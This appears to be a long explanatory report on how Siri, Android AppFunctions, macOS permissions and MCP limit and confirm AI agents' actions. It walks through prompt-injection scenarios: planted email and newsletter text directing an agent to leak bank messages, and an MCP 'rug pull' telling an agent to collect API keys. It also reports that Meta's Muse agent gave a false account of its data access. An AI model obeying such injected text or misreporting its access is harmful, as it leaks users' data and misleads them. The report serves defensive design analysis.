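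*Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* comes closest to explaining when Siri must ask before running a declared action. In it, a developer wanted Siri to warn that a command would delete 42 database entries before running it. An engineer replied that developers who don't adopt a schema can call `requestConfirmation` from inside `perform()`. This suggests that developers should arrange their own confirmations for custom intents, but it doesn't rule out an additional check by the system.

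A confirmation inside `perform()` runs later than Siri's own check. The app's code has already started, so the developer has to put the steps in the right order:

```swift
func perform() async throws -> some IntentResult {
    // Find the entries to delete, but change nothing yet
    // Call requestConfirmation; stop if the user declines
    // Delete the entries
}
```

If the developer's code deletes the data before it asks for confirmation, the user's refusal comes too late. But code inside the app can look up details that Apple's general description of an action doesn't contain, such as that this command would delete 42 entries.

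In a June question session, Apple's engineers discussed why the company had chosen fixed schemas over a more flexible system of skills written in Markdown. According to Apple's summary, fixed schemas let the system guarantee a "predictable, and safe experience" across apps, which would be harder with an open system. Five months later, Apple introduced custom actions and Markdown skills. It may have found another way to assess their risk, but until it explains how, developers would be wise to assume that Siri won't ask before running a custom intent, and to add their own confirmation step to any that could do harm.

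### Orders and payments

Press reports disagree about whether Siri AI can buy things without approval. Hindustan Times reports that Siri AI will not allow "autonomous task execution such as automated shopping or payments", but the article cites no source for this and gets the version numbers of the new betas wrong in its opening sentence. ETV Bharat reports that people will be able to ask Siri AI to place an order, and mentions no approval rule.

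Apple's announcement, which Tsai quotes, also gives placing an order as an example of a custom action that Siri AI can carry out, but the quoted passages don't mention approval either. Both press reports could be correct if Siri can place an order that someone requests but can't decide to buy something by itself. Even then, we wouldn't know whether Siri asks for confirmation after the request.

The session doesn't establish when Siri must ask before running a declared action. The speaker who wants to "always ask" before ordering tea is describing a choice a developer makes for an app's own agent, not a rule for Siri.

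Whether Siri must ask before making a purchase may depend heavily on how Apple treats custom intents. In the June question session, one person said there was no finance schema, and Apple didn't dispute this in its summary of the answer. An app whose payment action fits no other schema would therefore have to offer it as a custom intent, without the risk classification a schema provides.

As of November 2026, there is no public evidence that Siri always asks before an order or payment. Apple may still add such a rule in the terms and policies that, according to Infobae's *Apple permitirá usar Siri AI con la voz de otras aplicaciones* (2026), it has yet to publish. Developers who need Siri to always ask have to build the confirmation into the intent. The shop or payment service may also require its own separate approval.

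### What outsiders cannot inspect

Apple's speakers describe the parts of the risk check but not how they combine. They don't give a risk value for each schema, list which facts make up the system's state, or say how much risk counts as high. They don't say whether Risk Evaluation follows fixed rules or uses a model. If it uses a model that reads the same untrusted text as Siri's model, an attacker might be able to influence both.

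The speakers also report no test results, so developers don't know how often the check misses an injected action or how often it interrupts an action the user intended.

Developers can run experiments, but the results depend on the state of the system. Loose Leaf's team might ask Siri to delete a photo 20 times and see a confirmation each time, but they still can't be sure that Siri will ask on the twenty-first attempt if someone has just opened an email from a stranger. The authentication rule is easier to investigate because a developer can try a weaker policy and read the required minimum in the error message.

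Apple may have good reason to keep the details private, since an attacker who knew exactly what raised the risk score could try to stay below the limit. But without those details, developers can't tell their users when Siri will ask. Dana's calendar contract, by contrast, requires confirmation "if the event has other guests", so anyone who reads it can predict when the agent will ask. Apple's speakers recommend deterministic checks because such checks are easy to audit, but nobody outside the company can audit the rules behind Siri's confirmations.

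### What developers have asked for

Some developers have posted on Apple's forum asking for more control, but their posts are not evidence that the existing checks have failed.

In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether an intent can declare its own level of risk and whether apps can show users a record of what Siri did for them. The developer also asked what happens when a multi-step task fails halfway through. An Apple engineer replied that the question session was about the Foundation Models framework and suggested asking in the main forums.

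*Enhancement*, a post by a developer, proposes that Apple add a policy hook, a checkpoint that would run before any intent's `perform()`. The hook would receive the intent, its parameters, the calling agent's identity and any hints about risk. It could then allow the action, warn the user, block the action or require confirmation, and it would save a record on the device. For example, agents could read a calendar freely but would always have to ask before making a payment. The developer makes a similar product for coding agents and promotes it in the post, so he has a stake in the idea.

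A third proposal, *Pre-Effectuation Execution Finality for Siri and App Intents*, separates permission to call an intent from permission for one particular result to take effect. Siri could prepare a payment, but the money would not move until a protected check approved the amount, the recipient and other conditions. If the check failed or its result was unclear, the payment would not go through. The author argues that the same check could cover assistants from other companies if European competition law requires Apple to give them deeper access to its systems. The thread contains no reply from Apple.

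Such a check could stop some data poisoning that a classification by type of action would miss. Suppose an injected instruction replaces the tea shop's account with the attacker's. The action is still a payment, so its static risk doesn't change, but a rule that permits payments only to the shop would block it. Someone would have to write that rule in advance, and it would also stop Dana from paying a new shop until she or the developer changed it.

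## Android's permission lists and the functions apps declare for agents

Android apps have had to list the permissions they request since the first Android phones went on sale in 2008, so researchers have had years to study how developers and users treat these lists. Android 16, released in 2025, also lets apps declare functions for agents to call.

### Permissions in the manifest

Every Android app comes with a manifest, which AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of a document from Android's source code, defines as a file describing the app's properties. An assistant that manages Dana's calendar might include these lines:

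```xml
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.INTERNET" />
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.READ_CALENDAR" />
<uses-permission android:name="android.permission.WRITE_CALENDAR" />
```

If the app tries to use protected data that it hasn't requested permission for, Android refuses, and Dana can't grant a permission that the manifest leaves out. According to Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, Android classifies permissions by the restricted data and actions they allow. Internet access has the protection level "normal", so Android grants it at installation without asking. Calendar access is "dangerous", which means the user has to approve it. Android reserves some other permissions for software that came with the phone or for an app in a particular role, such as the user's chosen assistant.

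The permission list in an Android app's manifest names kinds of access, and each kind can cover many actions. With `WRITE_CALENDAR`, an app can move one meeting or delete every event. The manifest therefore can't express Dana's contract, which lets the assistant move a meeting within working hours but blocks deletion.

Before Android 6, people approved an app's dangerous permissions when they installed it. They saw a list and could accept all of it or go without the app.

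### What studies of permission lists found

Developers often requested more permissions than their apps used. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes Stowaway, a tool that compares the system calls in an app's code with the permissions in its manifest. Google's documentation was incomplete about which calls needed which permissions, so the researchers first worked this out by testing Android 2.2. They then ran Stowaway on 940 apps and found that about a third were over-privileged, meaning they requested at least one permission their code didn't need. They saw signs that developers were trying to follow least privilege but failing because of the poor documentation.

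A manifest limits an app to the permissions it names, but the study shows that it may name more than the app needs. Stowaway could measure the excess because an ordinary app's code shows which calls it can make. An agent's code doesn't show which tools the model will choose for a future request, so nobody can work out its minimum list the same way. Stowaway also counted a permission as needed whenever the code used it, even if the user gained nothing from that use.

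Most people didn't study the list before accepting it. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. The researchers concluded that the warnings didn't help most users make correct security decisions, although a notable minority noticed and understood them reasonably well. Tapping "Accept" granted the permissions, but it was weak evidence that the user had agreed to any particular one.

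Even someone who understood the list had to decide before seeing how the app would behave. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded when apps used protected resources, and collected 27 million records. About three quarters of the recorded requests came from apps the user couldn't see at the time.

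The researchers then interviewed the participants about specific times when an app had used protected data. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of requests. Their answers depended partly on whether the access made sense for what they were doing at the time. For example, a person may expect a map app to use their location during a drive but object if it does so at night, and permission granted at installation allows both.

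### Prompts at the time of use

Android 6, released in October 2015, moved the decision about dangerous permissions to when an app first needs them. The assistant asks for calendar access when Dana first tells it to move a meeting, so she can see why the app needs it. She can refuse and still use the rest of the app, or grant access and withdraw it later in the settings.

A prompt at first use removes the all-or-nothing choice, but it doesn't solve the whole problem that Wijesekera and colleagues found. Android stores Dana's answer, and the app may later use the permission for something she never considered. Asking every time would be impractical, because the apps in the study requested protected data so often that people would have faced constant prompts. Later versions of Android added narrower options, such as allowing location access only while the app is in use, and researchers have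 tried to predict users' decisions from their earlier choices.

### Declaring a function for agents

AppFunctions is Android's framework for apps to declare actions that agents can call. For example, a note-taking app might declare a function that creates a note. Google also calls it "Android MCP" because the app acts like a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, except that it runs on the phone.

A developer writes a function in Kotlin, the main programming language for Android, and marks it as available to agents. Following the pattern in Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, Dana's calendar app could declare the action for moving an event like this:

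```kotlin
/**
 * Moves an event on the user's calendar.
 *
 * @param eventId The event to move.
 * @param newStart The new start date and time.
 * @return The updated event.
 */
@AppFunctionDeclaration(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun moveEvent(eventId: String, newStart: LocalDateTime): Event {
    // Move the event
}
```

The comment is part of the declaration. Because `isDescribedByKDoc` is true, the library includes the comment in the function's description, where the agent's model can read it. The process then works as follows:

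1. When the developer builds the app, Google's library generates an XML file that lists every declared function.
2. Android reads this file on the phone and adds the functions to its index.
3. An agent searches the index and receives the functions' descriptions.
4. The agent's model chooses a function and fills in its parameters.
5. Android starts the app if necessary and runs the function, and the agent receives the result.

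In Google's overview, a user asks an agent to find a noodle recipe in an email from Lisa and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and passes them to the list app. A July post on the Android Developers Blog (2026) gives the example of a travel app with functions for reading an itinerary, adding an event to it and saving a voice note.

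An app can switch its functions on and off. In Google's *Add the AppFunctions API to your app*, a function starts disabled, and the app enables it after checking that the feature is available to this user. Android won't run a disabled function. From Android 17, an app can also register functions that exist only while a certain screen is open. The app must still list these functions in the XML file it ships with, and registering any other function fails with an error, according to Google's *AppFunctionManager*.

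The declaration gives each parameter a type, but the developer still has to check the values. A default written in Kotlin doesn't apply when an agent makes the call. If an email search function has a default limit of 10 results and the agent leaves the limit out, the function receives 0. If the app treats 0 as "no limit", the search could return the whole mailbox. Google tells developers to test blank strings, out-of-range numbers and near misses such as "dollars" for "USD", because the values come from a model rather than a menu or date picker.

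Developers can use a separate instruction file to describe how their functions work together and add constraints. Like Apple's app skills, this file guides the agent, but Google describes no check in Android that would enforce the constraints.

### Which agents may call

An app can always call its own functions, for instance through a built-in agent. An agent needs the `EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS` permission to find and call functions in other apps. Google's overview describes this as a privileged permission that Android grants only to authorized system assistants.

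Google's reference page for permissions lists the same permission as "normal", the same protection level as internet access, but adds that Android checks callers against an allowlist when they use AppFunctions. The two descriptions are compatible if any app can hold the permission but only approved agents can use it. Android would then enforce access through the allowlist, and a reader could tell little from the manifest about which apps can act as agents. The page doesn't say who maintains the allowlist.

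The rules have changed several times. Android Authority found that in early versions of Android 16, only a system app in the assistant role could hold the permission, which in practice meant the Google app. The copy of Android's source code hosted by e Foundation shows a later change that opened the permission to other privileged system apps. Another part of that copy treats access as impossible to grant if the agent isn't on the device's allowlist.

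The app that receives a call can't treat these agents differently, because from Android 17, Android leaves the caller's name blank when it passes on a call, according to Google's *android.app.appfunctions*. Google had already advised developers to make their functions behave the same way for every caller. A calendar app therefore can't let Gemini move meetings while limiting a less trusted agent to reading them, and has to leave that choice to Android and the user.

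### What the user has to approve

Google added user controls for AppFunctions in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface. Android can now record whether a particular agent may use a particular app. Google's *AppInteractionManager* describes settings pages where a person can see all the agents on the phone, the apps each one can use and the agents that can use a given app.

However, if the calendar app's developers have not opted into the new controls, the agent doesn't have to ask, because Android automatically gives it "always allow" access at installation. Dana can restrict or block that access in the settings, but she has to know that the agent has it. This resembles the approval at installation that Android 6 replaced, except that Dana doesn't see a list to accept.

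Developers can stop Android from automatically granting access by adding a property to their app's manifest. Google says a future version of Android will ignore this property. Google describes the automatic grant as a way to stay compatible with older apps, so it will probably apply the new controls to every app eventually, but it has given no date.

When an app supports the controls, an agent can start a session and name the apps it needs. Android may then ask the user to consent. According to Google's *AppInteractionSession*, this consent can last for the whole session, so the user doesn't have to consent again when the agent returns to the same app for the same task. A session ends when the agent closes it or the time limit is reached.

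This grant covers a whole app, and the documented controls don't distinguish between its functions. Suppose Dana makes the noodle request and approves the email and shopping-list apps. Lisa's email contains planted text telling the agent to find the latest message from Dana's bank and add it to the list, which Dana shares with her flatmates. The agent would call the same search and list functions in the same two apps. Dana has already approved both apps, so Android has no reason to prompt her again.

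Google's guide to declaring functions describes no setting that would make Android ask the user before a particular function runs, though the agent or the app can add its own confirmation. To reduce risk, the guide mainly advises developers to offer only safe, non-destructive actions, such as creating a task or searching notes. It also advises them to limit the data that each function returns. The function runs on the phone, which InfoQ (2026) describes as better for privacy, but Google warns that an agent may process a request on a server, so the data the function returns may leave the phone.

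### AppFunctions in late 2026

Google presented AppFunctions to developers in a February 2026 post on the Android Developers Blog (2026), along with an integration between Gemini and Samsung's photo gallery on the Galaxy S26. A user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat and see the results without opening the gallery.

Most developers can't yet offer their functions to the public through Gemini. As of 30 November 2026, they have to apply for a developer preview and submit their app to Google. Until Google's system lists the connected app as published, only testers named by the developer can use it with Gemini, and only in the submitted version. The supporting library reached its first release candidate on 4 November and has no stable release, according to Google's *appfunctions*. Adopting AppFunctions is optional under Google's *AEP guideline*, which sets the rules for an early access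 program for app developers.

The user controls are newer still. Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), which was generated on 28 August and compares two versions of the interface, lists them as additions since a beta. Three days later, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reported a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings, for agents that can read information or take actions in apps. The page was still empty on the reporters' phone.

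QPR2, the second quarterly update to Android 17, began reaching Pixel phones on 10 November, according to ENTER.CO's *Android 17 mejora la seguridad y estos son los Pixel compatibles*. The version labels suggest it contains the 37.2 interface, although Google doesn't state this in the comparison. ENTER.CO's account of the features Google highlighted on 1 December doesn't mention controls for agents.

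### When Gemini uses the screen instead

For apps without declared functions, Google offers screen automation, a beta feature in which Gemini opens an app and taps through it as a person would. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists examples, including booking a ride, reordering a coffee and adding milk and eggs to a grocery cart. In June 2026, the feature was available only to adults, only in English and only in selected apps. It worked on the Galaxy S26 series in the United States and Korea, and on the Pixel 10, 10 Pro and 10 Pro XL in the United States.

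If Gemini can do the task through a connected app, it uses that connection instead of screen automation. Google says that screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available as connected apps. This helps with complete mediation, since Gemini shouldn't be able to get around a missing delete function by opening Dana's calendar and tapping "Delete".

Screen automation has its own permission, which lets Gemini read and operate other apps' screens and does not distinguish between actions. The choices are "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". 9to5Google found "Ask every time" selected by default in a beta of Android 16.

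Gemini works in a virtual window on the phone. Google says the window limits Gemini to certain apps and keeps it away from the rest of the device. The user can watch its progress, stop the task or take over at any time. For a grocery order, Gemini might fill the cart and then ask the user to place the order.

According to Google's help page, Gemini may hand control back to the user to enter passwords or payment details, sign in, create an account or complete a transaction. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before certain other actions, such as messaging a driver or changing a delivery address. The words "aims to" matter because Google warns on the same page that Gemini might buy something without permission, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection and says that users are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected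 purchases.

Gemini is appealing partly because it can continue in the background after the user closes the chat, but someone who has put the phone away may not see a wrong tap in time to intervene. The virtual window can limit where Gemini acts even when nobody is watching. Within an app that Gemini is allowed to use, the user depends much more on Gemini recognising when to stop.

### Who may call, and who sets the risk level

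Apple reserves App Intents for Siri and other parts of its own system. AppFunctions also works mainly for system assistants for now, but Google designed it for more than one agent. Its settings pages list agents separately, and according to its overview, callers can include agents, apps and assistants such as Gemini. If Google or a phone maker approves another company's agent, that agent could call the same functions without changes to the apps that declared them.

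Apple also classifies the risk of actions that adopt its schemas. On Android, Google advises developers about risk but lets them decide which functions are safe enough to declare. The agent then decides whether a particular call needs confirmation.

Android developers may disagree about which functions are safe. Google's guide recommends non-destructive tasks, but its early access guideline suggests functions for ordering food, supporting purchases and locking doors. A mistaken call to one of these could spend a user's money or lock them out of their house, even though none of them deletes anything.

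## Broad access on the Mac, where actions are not declared

An agent on a Mac can use apps that haven't declared any actions for it. If Dana gives it broad access, it can read other apps' files from the disk and operate their windows as she would. Companies other than Apple have a reason to ask for broad access, since Siri appears to be the only agent that can use App Intents.

### Full Disk Access

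Ordinary file permissions on a Mac control which users can read a file. In macOS Mojave, released in 2018, Apple added a second layer that controls which apps can read certain sensitive data. A year later, macOS Catalina extended this layer to folders such as Documents and Downloads, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Opening documents, SIP and quarantine flags in Catalina* (2019) explains. When Dana double-clicks a document, macOS treats the double-click as a sign that she wants to open it and shows no prompt. A program that goes through her documents on its own needs her consent.

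macOS itself enforces the limits on what an app can access. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026), when an app requests a protected folder, one system process checks with another, called TCC, whether the app has approval. Full Disk Access gives an app this approval in advance for most of the protected data on the Mac. The app can then read, change, delete and export mail, photos and much else, although ordinary file permissions still apply.

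Apple introduced Full Disk Access largely for system-wide backups, according to TechRadar's *Apple will start limiting Mac disk access for developers*. A backup program needs every file and handles them the same way each time it runs. An agent may need only one file, and its model decides which files to open after reading text that other people may have written.

If an app has trouble reaching a folder, the simplest fix is often to give it Full Disk Access. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) warns that this can leave many apps with unnecessary access to private data. macOS also made the permission easy to request. International Business Times UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that when an app tried to read a protected file, macOS refused but added the app to the Full Disk Access list with its switch off. The developer then only had to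 persuade the user to turn the switch on.

Before macOS 27, an attacker with Full Disk Access could change the user's privacy settings. Apple has since moved the database that stores them, according to a post Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*.

### Permission to control other apps

A second permission lets one app operate others. Apple called it Accessibility for years because assistive technology needs it, but window managers and keyboard launchers also rely on it. Apple renamed it "Device Control and Data Access" in macOS 27.

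In macOS 27.2, a single switch grants broad access. According to Apple's description, relayed from 9to5Mac in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), this access includes sending email, editing contacts, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app on the Mac. A user who wants a program to rearrange windows has to turn on the same switch as one who wants an agent to answer email.

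### Reading every file and archiving one message

Suppose Dana wants an agent to archive a newsletter. It could do this through a declared action or through either kind of broad access:

| Route | What an enforcement point can check | What else the same permission allows |
|---|---|---|
| Declared action `archive_message` | The action and the message's identifier | Archiving other messages |
| Control of Mail | Which app the agent is operating | Sending, forwarding and deleting messages |
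| Full Disk Access | Which file the agent is opening | Reading, changing or deleting most files on the Mac |

A contract could limit the declared action to messages from certain senders, or to 20 messages at a time. Neither broad permission allows such a limit, because macOS can't identify a newsletter or the button that archives one.

Files are also a poor unit for dividing up private data. Messages keeps its conversations in a database, so an app that can open the database can read all of Dana's conversations. International Business Times UK makes a similar point about an assistant that needs only someone's messages but must request a permission that also exposes unrelated information. Because the app reads the database directly, Messages can't filter what it sees. A declared search action could return just the conversation Dana asked about.

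### The Muse dispute

In September 2026, Meta announced Muse, a personal agent with apps for the iPhone and Mac. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., tried it on an iPhone and on a Mac mini that he keeps for testing agents. Aten had been discussing the new iPhone with a podcast co-host in Messages, and Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good article, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*. Aten said he had never given Muse permission to read his messages.

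When Aten asked, Muse told him that its Mac app read incoming notifications but had no access to his chat history. He looked further and found that Muse was syncing a local Messages database and had reached row 187,462. He said he had not granted Full Disk Access, which an app should need to read that database.

Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without permission. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, said users must turn on both Full Disk Access and an optional Messages connector. Another Meta executive, David Singleton, said even a bug in the app couldn't get past these protections. He also said Muse's explanation about notifications was wrong.

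*Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a test of part of Meta's claim. Reece, an independent developer, added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs outside Apple's sandbox, to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked it. He then tried to have his app control Terminal, which runs typed commands and can have its own Full Disk Access. macOS displayed a prompt asking for his approval, which he thought Aten would have noticed.

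Reece's results make Meta's account more plausible, but he tried only two routes, on his own Mac, and he acknowledged that it is hard to find out afterwards what went wrong on Aten's. The switches in the settings are not perfect evidence either. In April, The Eclectic Light Company had described how an app could reach protected folders even when the settings showed access as denied. None of the reports on Muse suggests that this happened to Aten.

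Meta's account would mean that Aten gave an agent access to his messages without realising it, while Aten's would mean that Muse got around a protection that Apple and Meta both rely on. In either case, he couldn't find out what the agent had done by asking it, because its model produced a false explanation.

### Apple's warning of 2 October

On 2 October, Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the exposure. It said the risks would grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* reports that Apple also warned that an app that reads someone's messages exposes the people they write to without asking them.

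Apple promised additional controls that would let users grant this access only through "very explicit user action", but gave no date. TechRadar and Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* both connect the warning to the Muse dispute, though the passages they quote from Apple don't mention Meta.

The first beta of macOS 27.3 followed on 3 November. A researcher known as pdfu found two unfinished features in its code. With one, trying to read a protected file would no longer be enough to put an app in the Full Disk Access list. The other, "Private Folders", would let users grant access one folder at a time.

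### The changes of 16 November

Apple announced the new controls on 16 November, with the second beta of macOS 27.3. They work as follows:

- **Two settings instead of one.** Apple split "Device Control and Data Access" into "System & App Protection Override", for apps that automate or control other apps, and "Accessibility", for assistive technology.
- **Chosen apps.** Under the override setting, the user can pick which apps an automation tool may control.
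- **Chosen folders.** Some apps that request Full Disk Access can receive access to particular protected folders instead. Mynavi News' *Apple、フルディスクアクセスなどMacの権限設定を細分化 AIエージェント普及で* (2026) gives the example of a search tool that needs only one folder.
- **Ask every time.** For each app the tool may control, the user can choose between being asked every time and always allowing it.
- **An indicator.** macOS shows an indicator while one app is controlling another through the override.
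- **Existing grants.** Apps keep the access they already have, and the new steps apply only to new requests.
- **Entitlements.** Developers of backup software and assistive technology can apply for an entitlement, a special permission from Apple, so that new users can set up their apps as before. Apps that Apple already knows about don't need one for now.

Users can still grant an app full access. Before they do, Apple's new screen warns that "Your Mac will not be able to protect your data from" the app, and they have to confirm a list of what the app will be able to do. One item, as Engadget quotes it, is to read, change, delete and export all their data. The list describes a single broad grant, so users can't accept some items and refuse others, as they could under a contract with separate actions.

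Existing grants remain in effect, so people who granted the most access before November gain the least from the changes. International Business Times Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* points out that someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September has to find that setting and change it.

Even an experienced Mac developer struggled with the new settings. *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) describes a "Choose Apps" button, which leads to the narrow grant, and an "Override System Protections" button, which lets the app control the entire Mac. Tsai found Apple's use of "control" confusing because the separate Automation settings use the same word. He concluded that the full override apparently doesn't include Full Disk Access, although the warnings make it look as if it does. An app with the override could still get some of the same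 data by controlling other apps.

macOS 27.3 was still in beta at the start of December. Apple released the third beta to developers on 30 November, and Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026) expects the final versions in December, a month earlier than Voorhees had predicted for iOS. According to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*, Apple removed hidden options that had let testers turn off some of the new protections. It also made granting access a little easier. When a user clicks "+" to add an app, macOS now lists those that have recently asked.

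### An agent that may control Mail but not Messages

Suppose Dana installs an agent on her Mac after the update and wants help with her email:

1. She opens "System & App Protection Override", clicks "+" and selects the agent.
2. She clicks "Choose Apps", picks Mail and sets it to "always allow". She doesn't pick Messages.
3. She asks the agent to archive this month's newsletters. It starts to operate Mail, and the indicator appears.
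4. One newsletter contains hidden text telling any assistant to open Messages and copy the latest conversation into an email.
5. If the agent tries to control Messages, macOS should block it, because Messages isn't among the apps Dana chose.

Under the single switch in 27.2, the same agent could have operated Messages as freely as Mail. The new limit holds even if the newsletter completely misleads the model.

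Dana has to be careful with the other permissions she grants, though. If the agent also has Full Disk Access, it can read the Messages database from the disk without controlling the Messages app. If she adds Terminal to the agent's list and Terminal has Full Disk Access, the agent may also be able to read the database by typing a command.

The new setting offers very little protection inside Mail. The hidden text could include an instruction to forward Dana's latest email from her bank, and macOS would not block the agent from following it, since the agent would still be controlling only Mail. An agent that controls Mail already meets all three conditions of Willison's "lethal trifecta", so an attacker may not need Messages. Many online services also reset passwords by email, so control of Mail can lead to control of other accounts.

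A contract that allowed only `archive_message` would block the forwarding. It would also stop the agent from answering an email when Dana wanted it to, until someone added a reply action.

"Ask every time" has the same weakness as Siri's confirmations, because Dana will probably approve a prompt she expects, such as one that appears just after she asks the agent to archive newsletters. Mynavi News and Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* describe a request for access to an app, and neither mentions a prompt showing which message the agent is about to forward. People may also approve prompts without reading them when the prompts are frequent.

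### Complaints about the indicator and the warnings

Several early testers complained on Reddit that the indicator appears in the menu bar whenever an app uses the override and that they can't dismiss it. One called it "super annoying", especially for window managers and other apps they had already approved. Help Net Security reports that this change drew the most attention. The indicator is also less useful as a warning about an agent if a window manager keeps it on all day.

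*macOS 27.3*, on the German site ifun.de, summarises the developer Wojciech Kulik's objections to the approval process, which takes nine clicks and shows a large red warning symbol. Established tools such as Alfred, Raycast and Rectangle need this permission to move windows or respond to keys, and their users now see warnings about banking and health websites. Kulik argues that Apple mixes up the access it is granting with the harm that misuse could cause. For instance, he says the permission doesn't allow screen recording, although Apple's description of the 27.2 setting included it.

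Apple also shows the same warnings for apps from its App Store, even though additional technical restrictions give those apps much less power to control other apps. Kulik would prefer narrower permissions that match what each app does. The choice of target apps narrows access somewhat, but it doesn't distinguish between moving Mail's window and sending a message from Mail.

### Managed Macs

Before macOS 27, an employer's administrator could remotely use a configuration profile to give a security program Accessibility access on a Mac without prompting the employee. In the Apple forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer quoted documentation saying that Apple deprecated this ability in macOS 26.2 and removed it in 27.0.

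Under the replacement, the employee sees a prompt with the organisation's name, the app's name and the organisation's reason for the request. Apple's deployment guide lists the choices as "Allow" and "Not Now". If the employee chooses "Not Now", the standard prompt for each permission appears later.

Companies that make software for managed Macs objected in another thread, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*. One sells a security program that depends on Accessibility access, which an employee can now refuse to grant. Another said its program runs in the background without a window, so it has nowhere to show a prompt. The Apple engineer said the change was deliberate and later wrote, "We really want the user to be in control here."

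The betas of macOS 27 behaved inconsistently. In the fifth beta, one company found that macOS accepted its old profile but ignored the Accessibility part, so an administrator would see a permission listed that didn't work. Another found that the profile worked on a freshly reset Mac. After the sixth beta, two participants reported that they could grant the access by profile again, but that the employee could switch it off.

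In the test of the fifth beta, macOS ignored the Accessibility setting but still applied Full Disk Access from the profile. On that version, an employer could apparently still give a program access to most of the files on an employee's Mac without asking the employee.

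## Manifests for tool servers and for websites

An agent can also get tools from small programs that the user installs for it. Many of these programs follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP calls such a program a server, even if it runs on the user's computer. The server describes its tools to the agent, but the description doesn't limit what the server's code can do. AgentBound, a research system, adds a manifest that software enforces. For websites, another group of researchers has proposed a manifest that agents can read and choose to obey.

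### How an MCP server describes its tools

The agent's software, called the client, sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition of each tool. In the format set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the standard, a server for Dana's calendar might return this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_events",
  "description": "List the events on one day",
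  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "day": { "type": "string", "description": "Date to look up" }
    },
    "required": ["day"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server runs its own code and returns a result. If the server also uploaded Dana's events to a stranger, the tool's definition would not show it, as with side effects inside an app's `perform()`.

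Unlike an iPhone app, an MCP server can change its tools while an agent is using them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool whose description changes after the third call. The new description instructs the agent to read a configuration file and collect API keys, which are passwords for programs. Security researchers call this a rug pull, because the server behaves well until the user trusts it.

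A server may offer different tools to callers with different authorization. Dana's server could list `move_event` only for agents that may edit her calendar. It would still have to check each call, because an agent could request a tool that wasn't on its list. Since July, each request has carried the client's name, according to a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. The client fills in that name itself, so a server has to rely on credentials to verify who is calling.

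The standard applies the older meaning of "capability" to the identifiers that servers hand out, such as the number of a shopping basket. If callers have to log in, the identifier doesn't grant access by itself, and the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket. If there is no login, anyone who has the identifier can use the basket, so the standard recommends identifiers that are hard to guess and that expire.

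The MCP standard requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It recommends that clients show users the inputs and ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. But as Bühler and colleagues point out, MCP defines only the messages and the roles of the programs that exchange them, and leaves safety to their developers.

### What the read-only and destructive annotations promise

A server's developer can add annotations that describe how a tool behaves. In March 2026, a year after they became part of the standard, a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post reviewed the four that describe risk:

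| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

The defaults are cautious, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations can destroy data and reach the outside world. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

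Setting `readOnlyHint` to true doesn't make a tool read-only. A malicious server could mark `list_events` as read-only and delete Dana's calendar when the agent calls the tool. The current draft of Model Context Protocol on its official site requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the project's C# library, extends the warning to a tool's display title.

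The protocol's developers debated whether such hints were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. They compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

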